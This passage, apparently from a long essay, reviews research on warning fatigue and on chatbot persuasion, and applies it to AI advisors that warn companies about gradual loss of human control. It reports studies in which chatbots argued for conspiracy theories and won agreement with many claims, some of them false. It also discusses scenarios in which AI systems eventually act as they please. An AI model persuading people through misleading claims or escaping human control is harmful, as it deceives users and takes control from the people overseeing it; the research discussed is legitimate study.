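A scan can't show whether people obey a warning, so the researchers also built an app store for Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps from it. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules. At first they refused 87% of such apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings varied in design refused 76%.

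The students had learned which apps to refuse, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the decline. Habituation may not explain all of it either. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, which may have taught them that the warnings didn't matter, and refusing one meant looking for another. Both groups had these reasons to give in, so the 21-point gap between them measures the effect of varying the warnings' design, which prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

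In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning with the same design lowered the odds of refusal by about 2.7%. A student saw roughly 70 warnings in three weeks, enough to reduce the chance of refusal from nearly 90% to a little over half.

Habituation can also keep people from noticing that a message has changed. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, participants saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed.

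### Tornado warnings and icy roads

Loss of trust is harder to identify, because someone who ignores a warning may not have noticed it. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas where different shares of warnings had been false. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, after accounting for other differences.

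These areas may also differ in ways that the analysis missed. Surveys of residents complicate the explanation, because people disagree about what counts as a false alarm and their impression of how often their county has them doesn't match the record. Yet the recorded rate predicts how they respond to warnings. Hurricanes provide some evidence against warning fatigue, since most people who evacuate unnecessarily appear willing to leave again.

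In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn varied the number of false alarms. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing passed a threshold that differed between groups. Half of the groups also saw the chance of freezing.

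In LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), students who got no advice had an average expected cost of $1,084 a night, and perfect use of the forecasts would have cost $920.

| Chance of frost at which the aid recommended salting | Recommendations that were false alarms | Cost per night with advice only | Cost per night with advice and the chance of frost |
|---|---|---|---|
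| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% cut false alarms slightly but did not significantly improve decisions, trust or willingness to follow the advice. Showing the chance of frost helped much more. At the 20% threshold, advice alone moved students about a fifth of the way from the no-advice result to the best possible one, and adding the chance of frost moved them more than half of the way. But false alarms made up at least 53% of the recommendations in every group, so the experiment can't show what happens when warnings are usually right.

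Even the best-designed aid was wrong 64% of the time, which was not a flaw. When a disaster costs five times as much as the precaution, a good advisor recommends the precaution whenever the chance of disaster is above one in five, so many of its warnings are false alarms. If the disaster costs a hundred times as much, a 1% chance justifies a warning, and nearly all the warnings may be false alarms even though the advisor has made no mistake.

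Warning systems that give fewer false alarms usually miss more dangers. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had about equally large effects on tornado casualties. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the opposite.

### Drug alerts in clinics and hospitals

Electronic prescribing software may warn a doctor that a drug interacts badly with another or that the patient is allergic to it. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Override rates seem to have stayed high, as *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode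 92% of 7,098 alerts.

Clinicians can be right to override an alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. The researchers then reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

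In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analyzed the records of 112 clinicians at a network of primary care clinics around New York to learn whether the number of alerts matters. The clinicians got drug warnings and reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug warnings.

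The chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. A typical clinician saw about three per visit and accepted 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate would drop to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. If the extra reminder caused the drop, it would take up the clinician's time without increasing the number accepted.

Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by 5 percentage points. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so the drop was apparently due to the alerts rather than a busy schedule.

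Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders for months and found no steady decline in acceptance, which suggests little habituation. However, they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The evidence for overload is inconclusive. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, but those with sicker patients get more reminders and may have good reasons to postpone some. Clinicians who got more drug warnings accepted more reminders, the opposite of what we would expect from overload. The 2006 review also found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

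Asking people whether they feel fatigued may not settle the question either. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

### COVID-19 and the dispute over pandemic fatigue

In March 2020, British officials suggested that people would tire of strict COVID-19 measures if the government imposed them too early. Hundreds of behavioral scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence. Later that year, the World Health Organization's European office described pandemic fatigue as a gradual loss of motivation to follow the recommended precautions.

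Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) looked for fatigue in surveys of almost 240,000 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020. People reported wearing masks increasingly often as the year went on. They reported keeping their distance from others less for some months, then more. Overall, people became slightly less cautious.

This pattern suggests that people are more likely to keep up a precaution when it is easy. Wearing a mask takes little effort and can become a habit, whereas avoiding friends remains hard. But steady exhaustion would not explain why people began to keep their distance again towards the end of the year. They may have been responding to rising infections or new rules. The figures are also self-reported, and people tend to overstate how well they follow rules.

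The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury argued in 2021 that talk of fatigue misrepresented the British public, most of whom kept following most of the Covid rules. Compliance with self-isolation was much lower, but many people who broke it needed wages or practical help. Giving them more or fewer warnings would not have solved that problem.

Belief in warning fatigue can itself do harm. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, notes that officials facing floods or bushfires may play down the danger or delay warnings because they worry that the public will tire of them.

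### What restores attention

Sending fewer warnings is the obvious remedy for overload. Ancker and colleagues suggest cutting repeats for the same patient, which made up about a quarter of reminders and almost a third of drug warnings. The practices that had screened out unimportant drug alerts accepted a far larger share of their alerts than the New York clinics did, although the two systems differed in other ways.

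Choosing which alerts to drop is difficult, however. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found it problematic to switch alerts off for a whole hospital, because doctors' knowledge of drugs varies and departments monitor patients differently. An alert that is useless to a heart specialist may be new information to a surgeon. Some hospitals have instead tried ranking alerts by severity, but the evidence comes from single-site studies, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review.

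People also respond better to warnings they can act on. Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) combined studies of frightening health messages and found that the messages changed behavior most when people believed they could avert the danger. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found that frequent alerts that were false or required no action led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

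Trust may survive a false alarm if people can see what caused it. LeClerc cites research on driver warning systems which found that drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could recognize the cause. A driver who sees that a parked van set off the alarm has less reason to doubt the next one. A general explanation of how the system works may not be enough. In one of LeClerc's experiments, participants were told how the salting aid reached its advice and that following it would give better results in the long run, but this made no difference. In another, participants who began with inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

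### Warnings at each step of delegation to AI

Nobody appears to have tested how people respond when an AI advisor warns them each time they hand over a little more work, so any prediction is an inference from other kinds of warning. For example, a company might let an AI system draft its contracts, then negotiate with suppliers, and finally choose them, while its advisor warns at each step that the staff are losing the ability to run purchasing themselves.

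Habituation may be the easiest problem to reduce, because an AI advisor can word every warning differently. But students who saw warnings with varied designs still became less careful over three weeks.

Loss of trust is a greater danger. Suppose the company takes 100 steps, and each has a 1% chance of being the one it can't undo. If losing control would be bad enough, the advisor is right to warn every time, but about 99 of its 100 warnings will look false. The road managers learned by morning whether there had been frost, but the company might not learn for years which step mattered. It might also lose control gradually, with no decisive step, and then every warning would be accurate but look like a false alarm.

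A manager who oversees many AI agents may also get these warnings among dozens of routine approval requests, which makes overload more likely. Acting on the warnings means paying people to do work that a machine does more cheaply, and the cost rises with each step the company refuses to automate.

An advisor might do better to warn rarely, when the total passes a limit the company set in advance. For example, it could warn managers when staff would need more than a week to take purchasing back, and propose keeping three people trained to do so. It could also show how far the company had moved since the last warning, so that managers would not mistake a quiet year for a false alarm. But managers might treat its silence between warnings as approval, and a limit set too high would bring the warning too late.

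The 2026 review of hospital monitors found that staff sometimes disabled alarms on purpose because of alarm fatigue. A manager tired of an intent-aligned advisor's warnings could likewise tell it to stop.

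## Personal advice compared with mass campaigns: doctors and chatbots

Frequent warnings wear people out, and letters to millions of homes cut their electricity use by a percent or two. Personal advice might work better because an advisor can hear a person's reasons for doing nothing, answer them, and suggest what to do next. Doctors have long given this kind of advice, and researchers have measured how many patients follow it. Since 2024, researchers have also run large randomized trials with chatbots.

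### Five minutes with a doctor

A doctor's advice to stop smoking is the best-measured example. It usually takes about five minutes, during a visit about something else. *Physician advice for smoking cessation* (2013), a Cochrane review by Lindsay Stead and colleagues, found that across 17 trials, patients who got brief advice were 66% more likely to quit than patients who got none.

The 66% is a relative increase. Only about 2 or 3 smokers in 100 manage to quit for good in a given period without help, so 66% more is another 1 or 2. *Smoking prevalence and attributable deaths in Thailand*, which predicts the effects of tobacco policies, calls 66% the "smoking cessation rate" from brief advice, wrongly implying that two smokers in three would quit because a doctor told them to. *Health‐care interventions to promote and assist tobacco cessation* puts the gain at 2 percentage points after 6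 to 12 months, and *Quit in General Practice* cites 2.5 points after a year. *Effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions among adults* gives 3.6 points, but it includes trials with longer consultations, and some patients also got medication. It rates the evidence as low in certainty, partly because few trials tested whether people who said they had quit really had.

About 95 of every 100 smokers who get the advice keep smoking. Nearly all of them have heard that smoking kills, and smokers who quit get most of the benefit themselves. Addiction makes quitting unusually hard, so advice might achieve more with easier changes. But people have much weaker personal reasons to reduce a collective harm.

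Doctors can improve on these results by offering medication and practical help, but many don't. According to *Quit in General Practice*, only 28% of doctors in an Australian study set a quit date with their patients. Doctors blamed a lack of time and skills, and some were reluctant to raise a sensitive subject.

Mass campaigns reach far more people than personal advice does, but persuade a smaller share of them. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran a three-month campaign in which former smokers described their illnesses. Tim McAfee and colleagues (2013) surveyed smokers before and after it, and estimated that at least 100,000 quit for good. That was about 0.24% of the country's roughly 42 million smokers, or about an eighth of what a doctor's advice achieves per person. The estimate is less reliable than the trials because the campaign ran nationwide, so the researchers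 had no comparison group.

Some campaigns may have done better. *What works with men?* describes a media campaign against smoking in a single area. Over two years, the share of smokers fell by 2.2 percentage points there and rose by 1.3 points in a comparison area. But the study compared only two places and relied on self-reports. For young people, *The effectiveness of interventions to change six health behaviours* found some, but not strong, evidence that media campaigns prevent smoking, and concluded that information alone does not work.

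Doctors would have to advise 5 million additional smokers to match the American campaign's 100,000 quitters, which would take more than 400,000 hours at five minutes each. An AI advisor would not face this time limit. If it were as convincing as a doctor, and all 42 million smokers listened to it, about 840,000 more of them would quit. This is a good reason to expect more from AI advisors than from posters or letters, provided that they can be that convincing.

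### Arguing with conspiracy theories

Chatbots can be very effective at changing beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds by answering that evidence, while others talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. The discussions reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Even people with deeply entrenched beliefs changed their minds somewhat.

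*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to the notice, as summarized in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and his co-authors posted corrected data on 2,044 participants, and the 20% reduction remained. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

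Answering a person's own arguments seems to make a correction more persuasive. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 American election. A chatbot that addressed their specific claims reduced their confidence in those claims more than a simple statement that the claims were wrong. Whether the chatbot appealed to the participants' values or only to information made no significant difference.

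These results suggest that people do not simply ignore evidence they dislike, so someone who dismisses a collective risk might well take it seriously after a good conversation. Researchers have also tested chatbots on conspiracy theories about events so recent that investigators knew little about them, such as the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the chatbot could counter these theories too, partly by saying when there was too little information to draw a conclusion. An advisor warning of a gradual loss of human control would face a similar problem, because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

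But chatbots can also mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after talking to one that argued for the theory. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for one. An honest advisor can therefore help its user see a danger, but a company that wants to hide the danger can use the same technique if its model allows it.

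### Why chatbots outargue debate champions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Making the models bigger or tailoring arguments to participants' personal details mattered less. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information quickly. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

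In 2026 some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They paired participants with a human or an AI for a typed conversation about a British policy proposal, and the participants didn't know which they had. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

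The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, professional canvassers (people paid to persuade the public on behalf of charities and campaigns) by 6.9, and AI by about 13. The researchers then let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI was still more persuasive.

The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. It normally answered almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limit, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. The groups that made more claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

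An honest advisor can still be persuasive, since some of the models made fewer errors than the human persuaders. But its user's reaction is a poor way to judge whether it is honest. The researchers also told each AI which opinion to promote. An advisor that tries to do what its principal wants would also have to give the case against a warning, which might make the warning less persuasive.

### Intentions, petitions and donations

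A changed opinion does not necessarily lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first study, they also gave about 8 pence more to the organization behind the petition.

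The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and a chatbot free to combine all the methods raised them by 23.7. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already did. If the same holds for climate change, where many people are already worried, an advisor could do more by helping them act than by warning them again.

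Chatbots that discuss climate change have had more modest results:

- *Reservations.* *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* asked participants for their main reservation about climate change. The most common was that it has natural causes, and the next was feeling overwhelmed. A conversation about the reservation weakened it, while a standard message about the scientific consensus did not. The conversation also did more to increase donations to a climate charity and people's stated willingness to make sacrifices.
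- *Skepticism.* *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* found small effects on climate skeptics' beliefs and intentions. The changes in skepticism differed between its two experiments and did not last. Doubling the length of the conversation did not help.
- *Choosing what to do.* Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, recruited 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about climate change. A chatbot that knew how much each action would reduce emissions, and recommended actions that suited the participant, raised intentions to take effective ones by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with searching the web. It did not significantly beat an ordinary chatbot on intentions, and it did not raise support for climate policies. Participants did not intend to do more because they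 had learned which actions mattered most, so something else in the conversation must have motivated them.

The third experiment recorded only what people intended to do. Promising to fly less takes no effort, and the studies that measured donations or signatures asked for very little. None of the eleven messages in the 63-country experiment made people plant more trees, which is a reason for caution about intentions, although those messages could not reply to participants.

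Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared how well an AI and human canvassers could raise donations. The 18 canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to explain what each donation would achieve. But Karlan and Wood had found that adding evidence of a charity's effectiveness to fundraising letters made no overall difference to donations, so the conversation may have mattered more than the facts in it.

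### Vaccination

Vaccination is a better test than a £1 donation of whether people follow demanding advice, because it takes time and sometimes a good deal of money. Researchers have tried chatbots with parents deciding whether to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that causes most cervical cancer.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania led a randomized trial that compared chatbots with standard written materials among about 1,300 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) reports that the chatbots made hesitant parents more willing to vaccinate their children, but the written materials worked just as well. After 45 days, the chatbots' effect on intentions had disappeared, while a modest effect of the written materials remained. Neither method increased the number of children whose parents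 reported vaccinating them.

A Chinese trial had a much better result. Among parents of girls aged 12 to 15, about 7% of those who could use a chatbot for two weeks had their daughter vaccinated against HPV or booked an appointment, compared with about 2% of the others (Hou, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, 2025). They did this even though most families in China had to pay for the vaccine themselves. The chatbot also led more parents to consult health professionals (LSHTM, *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*). In Hong Kong, a chatbot persuaded more older people to be vaccinated against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection, than the standard approach did (Berdugo and Pan, *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, 2025).

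The two HPV trials differ in ways that could explain their results. The Chinese parents had two weeks to ask questions, while the parents in the other trial had a short conversation. The Chinese comparison group got only the usual care, and the other trial suggests that good leaflets might have reduced the difference between the groups. Few Chinese girls had been vaccinated, so the chatbot may have reached many parents who had no strong objection and just hadn't got around to it.

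### Months after the conversation

Most of these effects shrink quickly, although the studies measured them at different times.

| What researchers measured | Soon after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | About 20% lower | Still lower after two months |
| Agreement with a British policy proposal | 12.9 points higher | 1.9 points higher after 5 to 10 months |
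| Effect of the conversation about climate reservations | Reservations substantially weaker | 35% to 40% of the effect left after a month |
| Hesitant parents' intention to vaccinate against HPV | Higher, but no more than with written materials | No higher than in the comparison group after 45 days |
| Donation from a £1 bonus | 21.3 pence higher | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |

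About 85% of AI's effect on policy opinions faded, whereas savings from home energy letters faded by only 10% to 20% per year once the letters stopped. People who have been persuaded hear other arguments afterwards, but a household that has learned to switch off the lights does not need persuading again. Beliefs about past events may also be easier to change permanently than opinions on policy, which could explain why the effect on belief in conspiracy theories lasted. The human persuaders' effect on policy opinions faded to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, so AI's effect did not fade faster than theirs.

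How much this fading matters depends on the task. A parent needs to stay convinced only until the child gets the vaccine. Someone quitting smoking must keep it up, and the smoking trials counted people who were still not smoking months later. The chatbot trials did not follow a habit of this kind. An AI company that slowed down would have to keep choosing to do so as its rivals released new models. An advisor could repeat its case at each decision, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effect.

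### Advice against the listener's interest

Parents who pay for a child's vaccine and smokers who quit benefit their own family or themselves, unlike people who follow advice to make a sacrifice for strangers. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2024) gave people written advice before a task in which they could lie to earn more money. Advice that encouraged lying made people lie more, but advice that encouraged honesty, which meant earning less, did not make them more honest. The results were the same whether a person or an AI system had written the advice, and whether or not participants knew which.

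The experiment used short texts from an early language model, and a conversation with a current one might do better. The donation results show that a persuasive AI can get people to give up a little money for strangers. But giving up 21 pence from a bonus the researchers had just given them is a much smaller sacrifice than restraint in fishing can require. Ireland would have given up nearly 8,000 tonnes of mackerel by following scientific advice that its neighbors ignored.

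Unlike a mass campaign, personal advice can answer an objection that a poster's author didn't anticipate and arrive at the moment of a decision. The display that showed people their water use during a shower saved about three times as much water as a later report. An advisor can also turn a general worry into a first step, as a doctor does by setting a date for quitting.

None of this changes what rivals do. A smoker who quits gains just as much if every other smoker carries on. In the social dilemma with ten companies, a company that holds back ends up 4 units worse off whatever the other nine do. If its managers ask which choice would earn more, an honest advisor has to tell them that holding back would earn less. A doctor rarely faces this problem, because advice that is good for public health is usually good for the patient too. The company's advisor could still appeal to any concern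 the managers have for other people, or find a cheaper way to keep people in charge.

Persuading even a few companies is worthwhile when partial restraint helps, as in the social dilemma. There, each company that an advisor persuades loses 4 units but adds 1 unit to each of the other nine, a net gain of 5 for the group. In the coordination version, society becomes safer only if all ten hold back, so persuading a few does nothing. If each company had a 50% chance of holding back and private advice raised that to 70%, the chance that all ten hold back would rise from about 0.1% to 2.8%. The assumed 20-point effect of advice is about the size of the chatbots' effect on petition signing in the second study.

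## What the cases share and how AI advisors would differ

An AI advisor that persuades one company to hold back leaves its rivals free to carry on. In several historical cases this didn't matter much, because people gained by holding back even if others didn't, or because somebody could restrain the others. The table compares eight cases.

| Case | Actors | Gain from carrying on | Harm to the actor itself | Visible conduct | Cheap substitute | Who can enforce limits | What happened |
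|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Nearly 200 states, billions of people | Cheap energy | A small share, over decades | National totals | Solar and wind, recently | Each state at home | Fossil emissions 10% higher in 2025 than in 2015 |
| Antibiotics | Millions of doctors and patients | Short visits, satisfied patients | Slight, years later | Only with feedback | None needed for a cold | Health services and insurers | World use up 20.9% from 2016 to 2023 |
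| Mackerel | Six coastal states and Russia | This year's catch | Large, within years | Published catches | No | Nobody | Catches 39% above advice on average since 2010 |
| US federal fisheries | Eight councils | This year's catch | Large, within years | Recorded catches | No | Federal government | About 50 stocks rebuilt since 2000 |
| AI race | A few companies and states | Revenue and the lead | Possibly extreme, date unknown | Releases, but not training | No | Nobody yet | Pauses lasting weeks |
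| Ozone | Most states, a few large producers | Useful, cheap chemicals | Skin cancer, decades later | Air measurements | Yes, for spray cans at once | Governments, through trade bans | 99.5% phased out |
| Cape Town | The city's households | Gardens, long showers | Dry taps, within months | Meters and a public map | Few | The city | Household use down 48% |
| COVID-19, spring 2020 | Whole populations | Shopping and company | Illness, within weeks | Partly | Deliveries and remote work for some | State and local governments | Shop visits down 60 points, mostly without local orders |

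### Which features go with restraint

The main decision makers knew of the danger in all eight cases, so knowledge can't explain why only some of them held back. The number of actors can't explain it either, since a handful of governments overfish the mackerel they share, while millions of shoppers stayed home in 2020. Seeing what others do isn't enough, because anyone can look up how much mackerel each country caught, and the overfishing continues.

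People held back when it was in their own interest. Staying home protected the person who stayed home, and pump sprays cost no more than aerosol cans containing CFCs. Elsewhere an authority changed the incentives, as Cape Town did with fines and flow restrictors and as the United States did by tying fishing quotas to scientific advice. Where neither happened, most actors carried on as before.

This pattern is plausible, but the eight cases in the table can't prove it. They are well known because of how they turned out, and it is easy to find an explanation once the result is known. Even if each of the six features were either present or absent, they could combine in 64 ways, and eight cases cover at most eight of them. There are also counterexamples, such as the cod fishery off Newfoundland. Canada controlled most of it from 1977, but the stock collapsed and the government had to close the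 fishery in 1992. Government scientists had overestimated the number of fish for years, so the government set catch limits too high, even though it was able to enforce them.

### Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom studied why some communities keep a shared forest, fishery or irrigation system going for centuries while others ruin theirs. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), she recalls spending weeks searching for specific rules that the successful communities had in common and finding none. They shared more general features, which she described in 1990 as eight design principles.

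*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 77 cases. A case supports a principle if the community followed the principle and succeeded, or did not follow it and failed. The last column applies the principles to the mackerel dispute.

| Principle | Supporting cases per contrary case | North-East Atlantic mackerel |
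|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | 5.3 for who may use the resource, 2.2 for the resource itself | No, the fish moved and more states claimed them |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | 5.0 and 10.0 | No agreed shares |
| Users help make the rules | 2.8 | Yes |
| Monitoring | 3.8 for having monitors, 11.7 for monitors who answer to the users | Yes, through ICES |
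| Penalties that start small and grow | 2.3 | Rarely, as with the 2026 measures against Russia |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 3.2 | No |
| Outside governments let users organize | 2.2 | Yes, the users are governments |
| Small groups organized within larger ones | 2.0 | Partly, since the EU divides its own quota |

The mackerel states monitor catches well, but they have no agreed shares and few penalties. The principles would lead us to expect trouble.

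The evidence is strongest for monitors who answer to the users. They were present in 27 of 29 successful communities and only one of nine failures. Ostrom explains this by conditional cooperation, meaning that people will follow a costly rule if they believe most others follow it too. A monitor gives them a reason to believe it. The first fine is often too small to make cheating unprofitable, but the offender learns that somebody noticed, and everyone else learns that cheats get caught. In the earlier example of three matchers and a free-rider, monitoring and small fines could stop the decline before the matchers gave up.

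The figures need some caution because only 38 of the 77 cases contained enough information to judge this principle, and Cox and colleagues relied on what the original researchers had written. Those researchers may have looked harder for monitors when they knew a scheme had lasted. Most of the communities were also small and could exclude outsiders, but nobody can be excluded from the atmosphere. *Societal causes of, and responses to, ocean acidification* argues that large, scattered groups of anonymous people usually need a government or another third party to make them cooperate.

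The principles also don't explain how a group gets started. Ostrom points out that writing rules is itself a social dilemma, because everyone benefits from them whether or not they helped. In the laboratory experiment in *Learning from regulatory failure*, 96% of groups that could talk agreed on how to conserve a shared resource, but only about a third set up penalties for breaking the agreement. Those that did cooperated better, with a median score of about 398 tokens compared with 358. Because groups chose whether to have penalties, the ones that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. Governments likewise agreed on a temperature goal in Paris but not on penalties.

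### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

No authority stands above governments, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Scott Barrett developed much of this theory in the 1990s. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes how a treaty can hold together without a court. Members do more as their number grows, so when a country leaves, the others do less, which punishes it for leaving.

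The example of the ten companies shows how little such a treaty may achieve. Holding back costs a company 5 units and gives 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself. Suppose treaty members hold back only if this leaves them better off than if nobody did. They then need at least six members. With exactly six, each member gets 1 unit. If one left, the other five would only break even and would stop holding back, so the one that left would lose its unit and has no reason to leave. Each of the four outsiders gets 6 units and would get only 2 by joining, so none of them joins. The ten companies earn 30 units in total, when they could have earned 50 if all of them had held back.

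The treaty can shrink when its members have to give up less. If each company gave up 1.5 units by holding back, two members would be enough to make it worthwhile, and a third would do better by leaving. Only two companies would hold back, although full cooperation would be worth more than before. Barrett's theory implies that large treaties of this kind last mainly when they achieve little more than countries would have done anyway.

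Trade penalties can change this. Suppose that each member refuses to do business with outsiders, which costs an outsider 0.6 units per member and costs the members nothing. At the original cost of 5 units, a company choosing whether to join now faces these results:

| Other companies in the treaty | Result if it stays out | Result if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3 |
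| 9 | 3.6 | 5 |

Once seven others have joined, joining is the better choice, so the social dilemma has become a coordination problem. Barrett explains the success of the ozone treaty this way. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for a climate club, whose members would give each other trade benefits denied to outsiders. The difficulty is getting the first seven to join. In practice, trade penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the threat less believable.

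*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* lists three incentives a treaty must provide: to sign up to deep cuts, to stay in, and to do what was promised. The Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country partly because it demanded so little. Companies and states that wanted to slow the AI race would need all three incentives, and access to advanced chips is the most obvious benefit they could withhold from outsiders.

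### Is disempowerment a personal danger or a shared loss?

Gradual disempowerment resembles COVID-19 in 2020 if each person mainly stands to lose their own power, in which case a warning could change behavior a great deal. It resembles the mackerel fishery if each person gains by delegating to AI while everyone shares the loss.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson leans towards seeing gradual disempowerment as a personal danger, at least for the few people in charge, because he expects AI systems to warn them and governments to be able to regulate companies. Even if the leaders failed to reach a deal, he thinks, they could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems competed economically or militarily, then come out and control whatever those systems had won. He adds that a gradual danger leaves time to study it and respond.

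Davidson also made the best case he could against his own view. Hundreds of people might be in charge, including officials whose job is to check one another. They would not expect to die, only to lose influence over a distant future, so their selfish reasons to act would be weak. Some would refuse a good deal with people they considered wicked, as happens in wars. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought events on such a scale were unlikely.

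Critics replied that a leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a century and his AI then does as it pleases. The more leaders accept such bargains, the harder it is for the rest to refuse, because they need power now to have any later. Critics also objected that cooperation creates a gain with no obviously correct way to divide it, a problem the mackerel states share.

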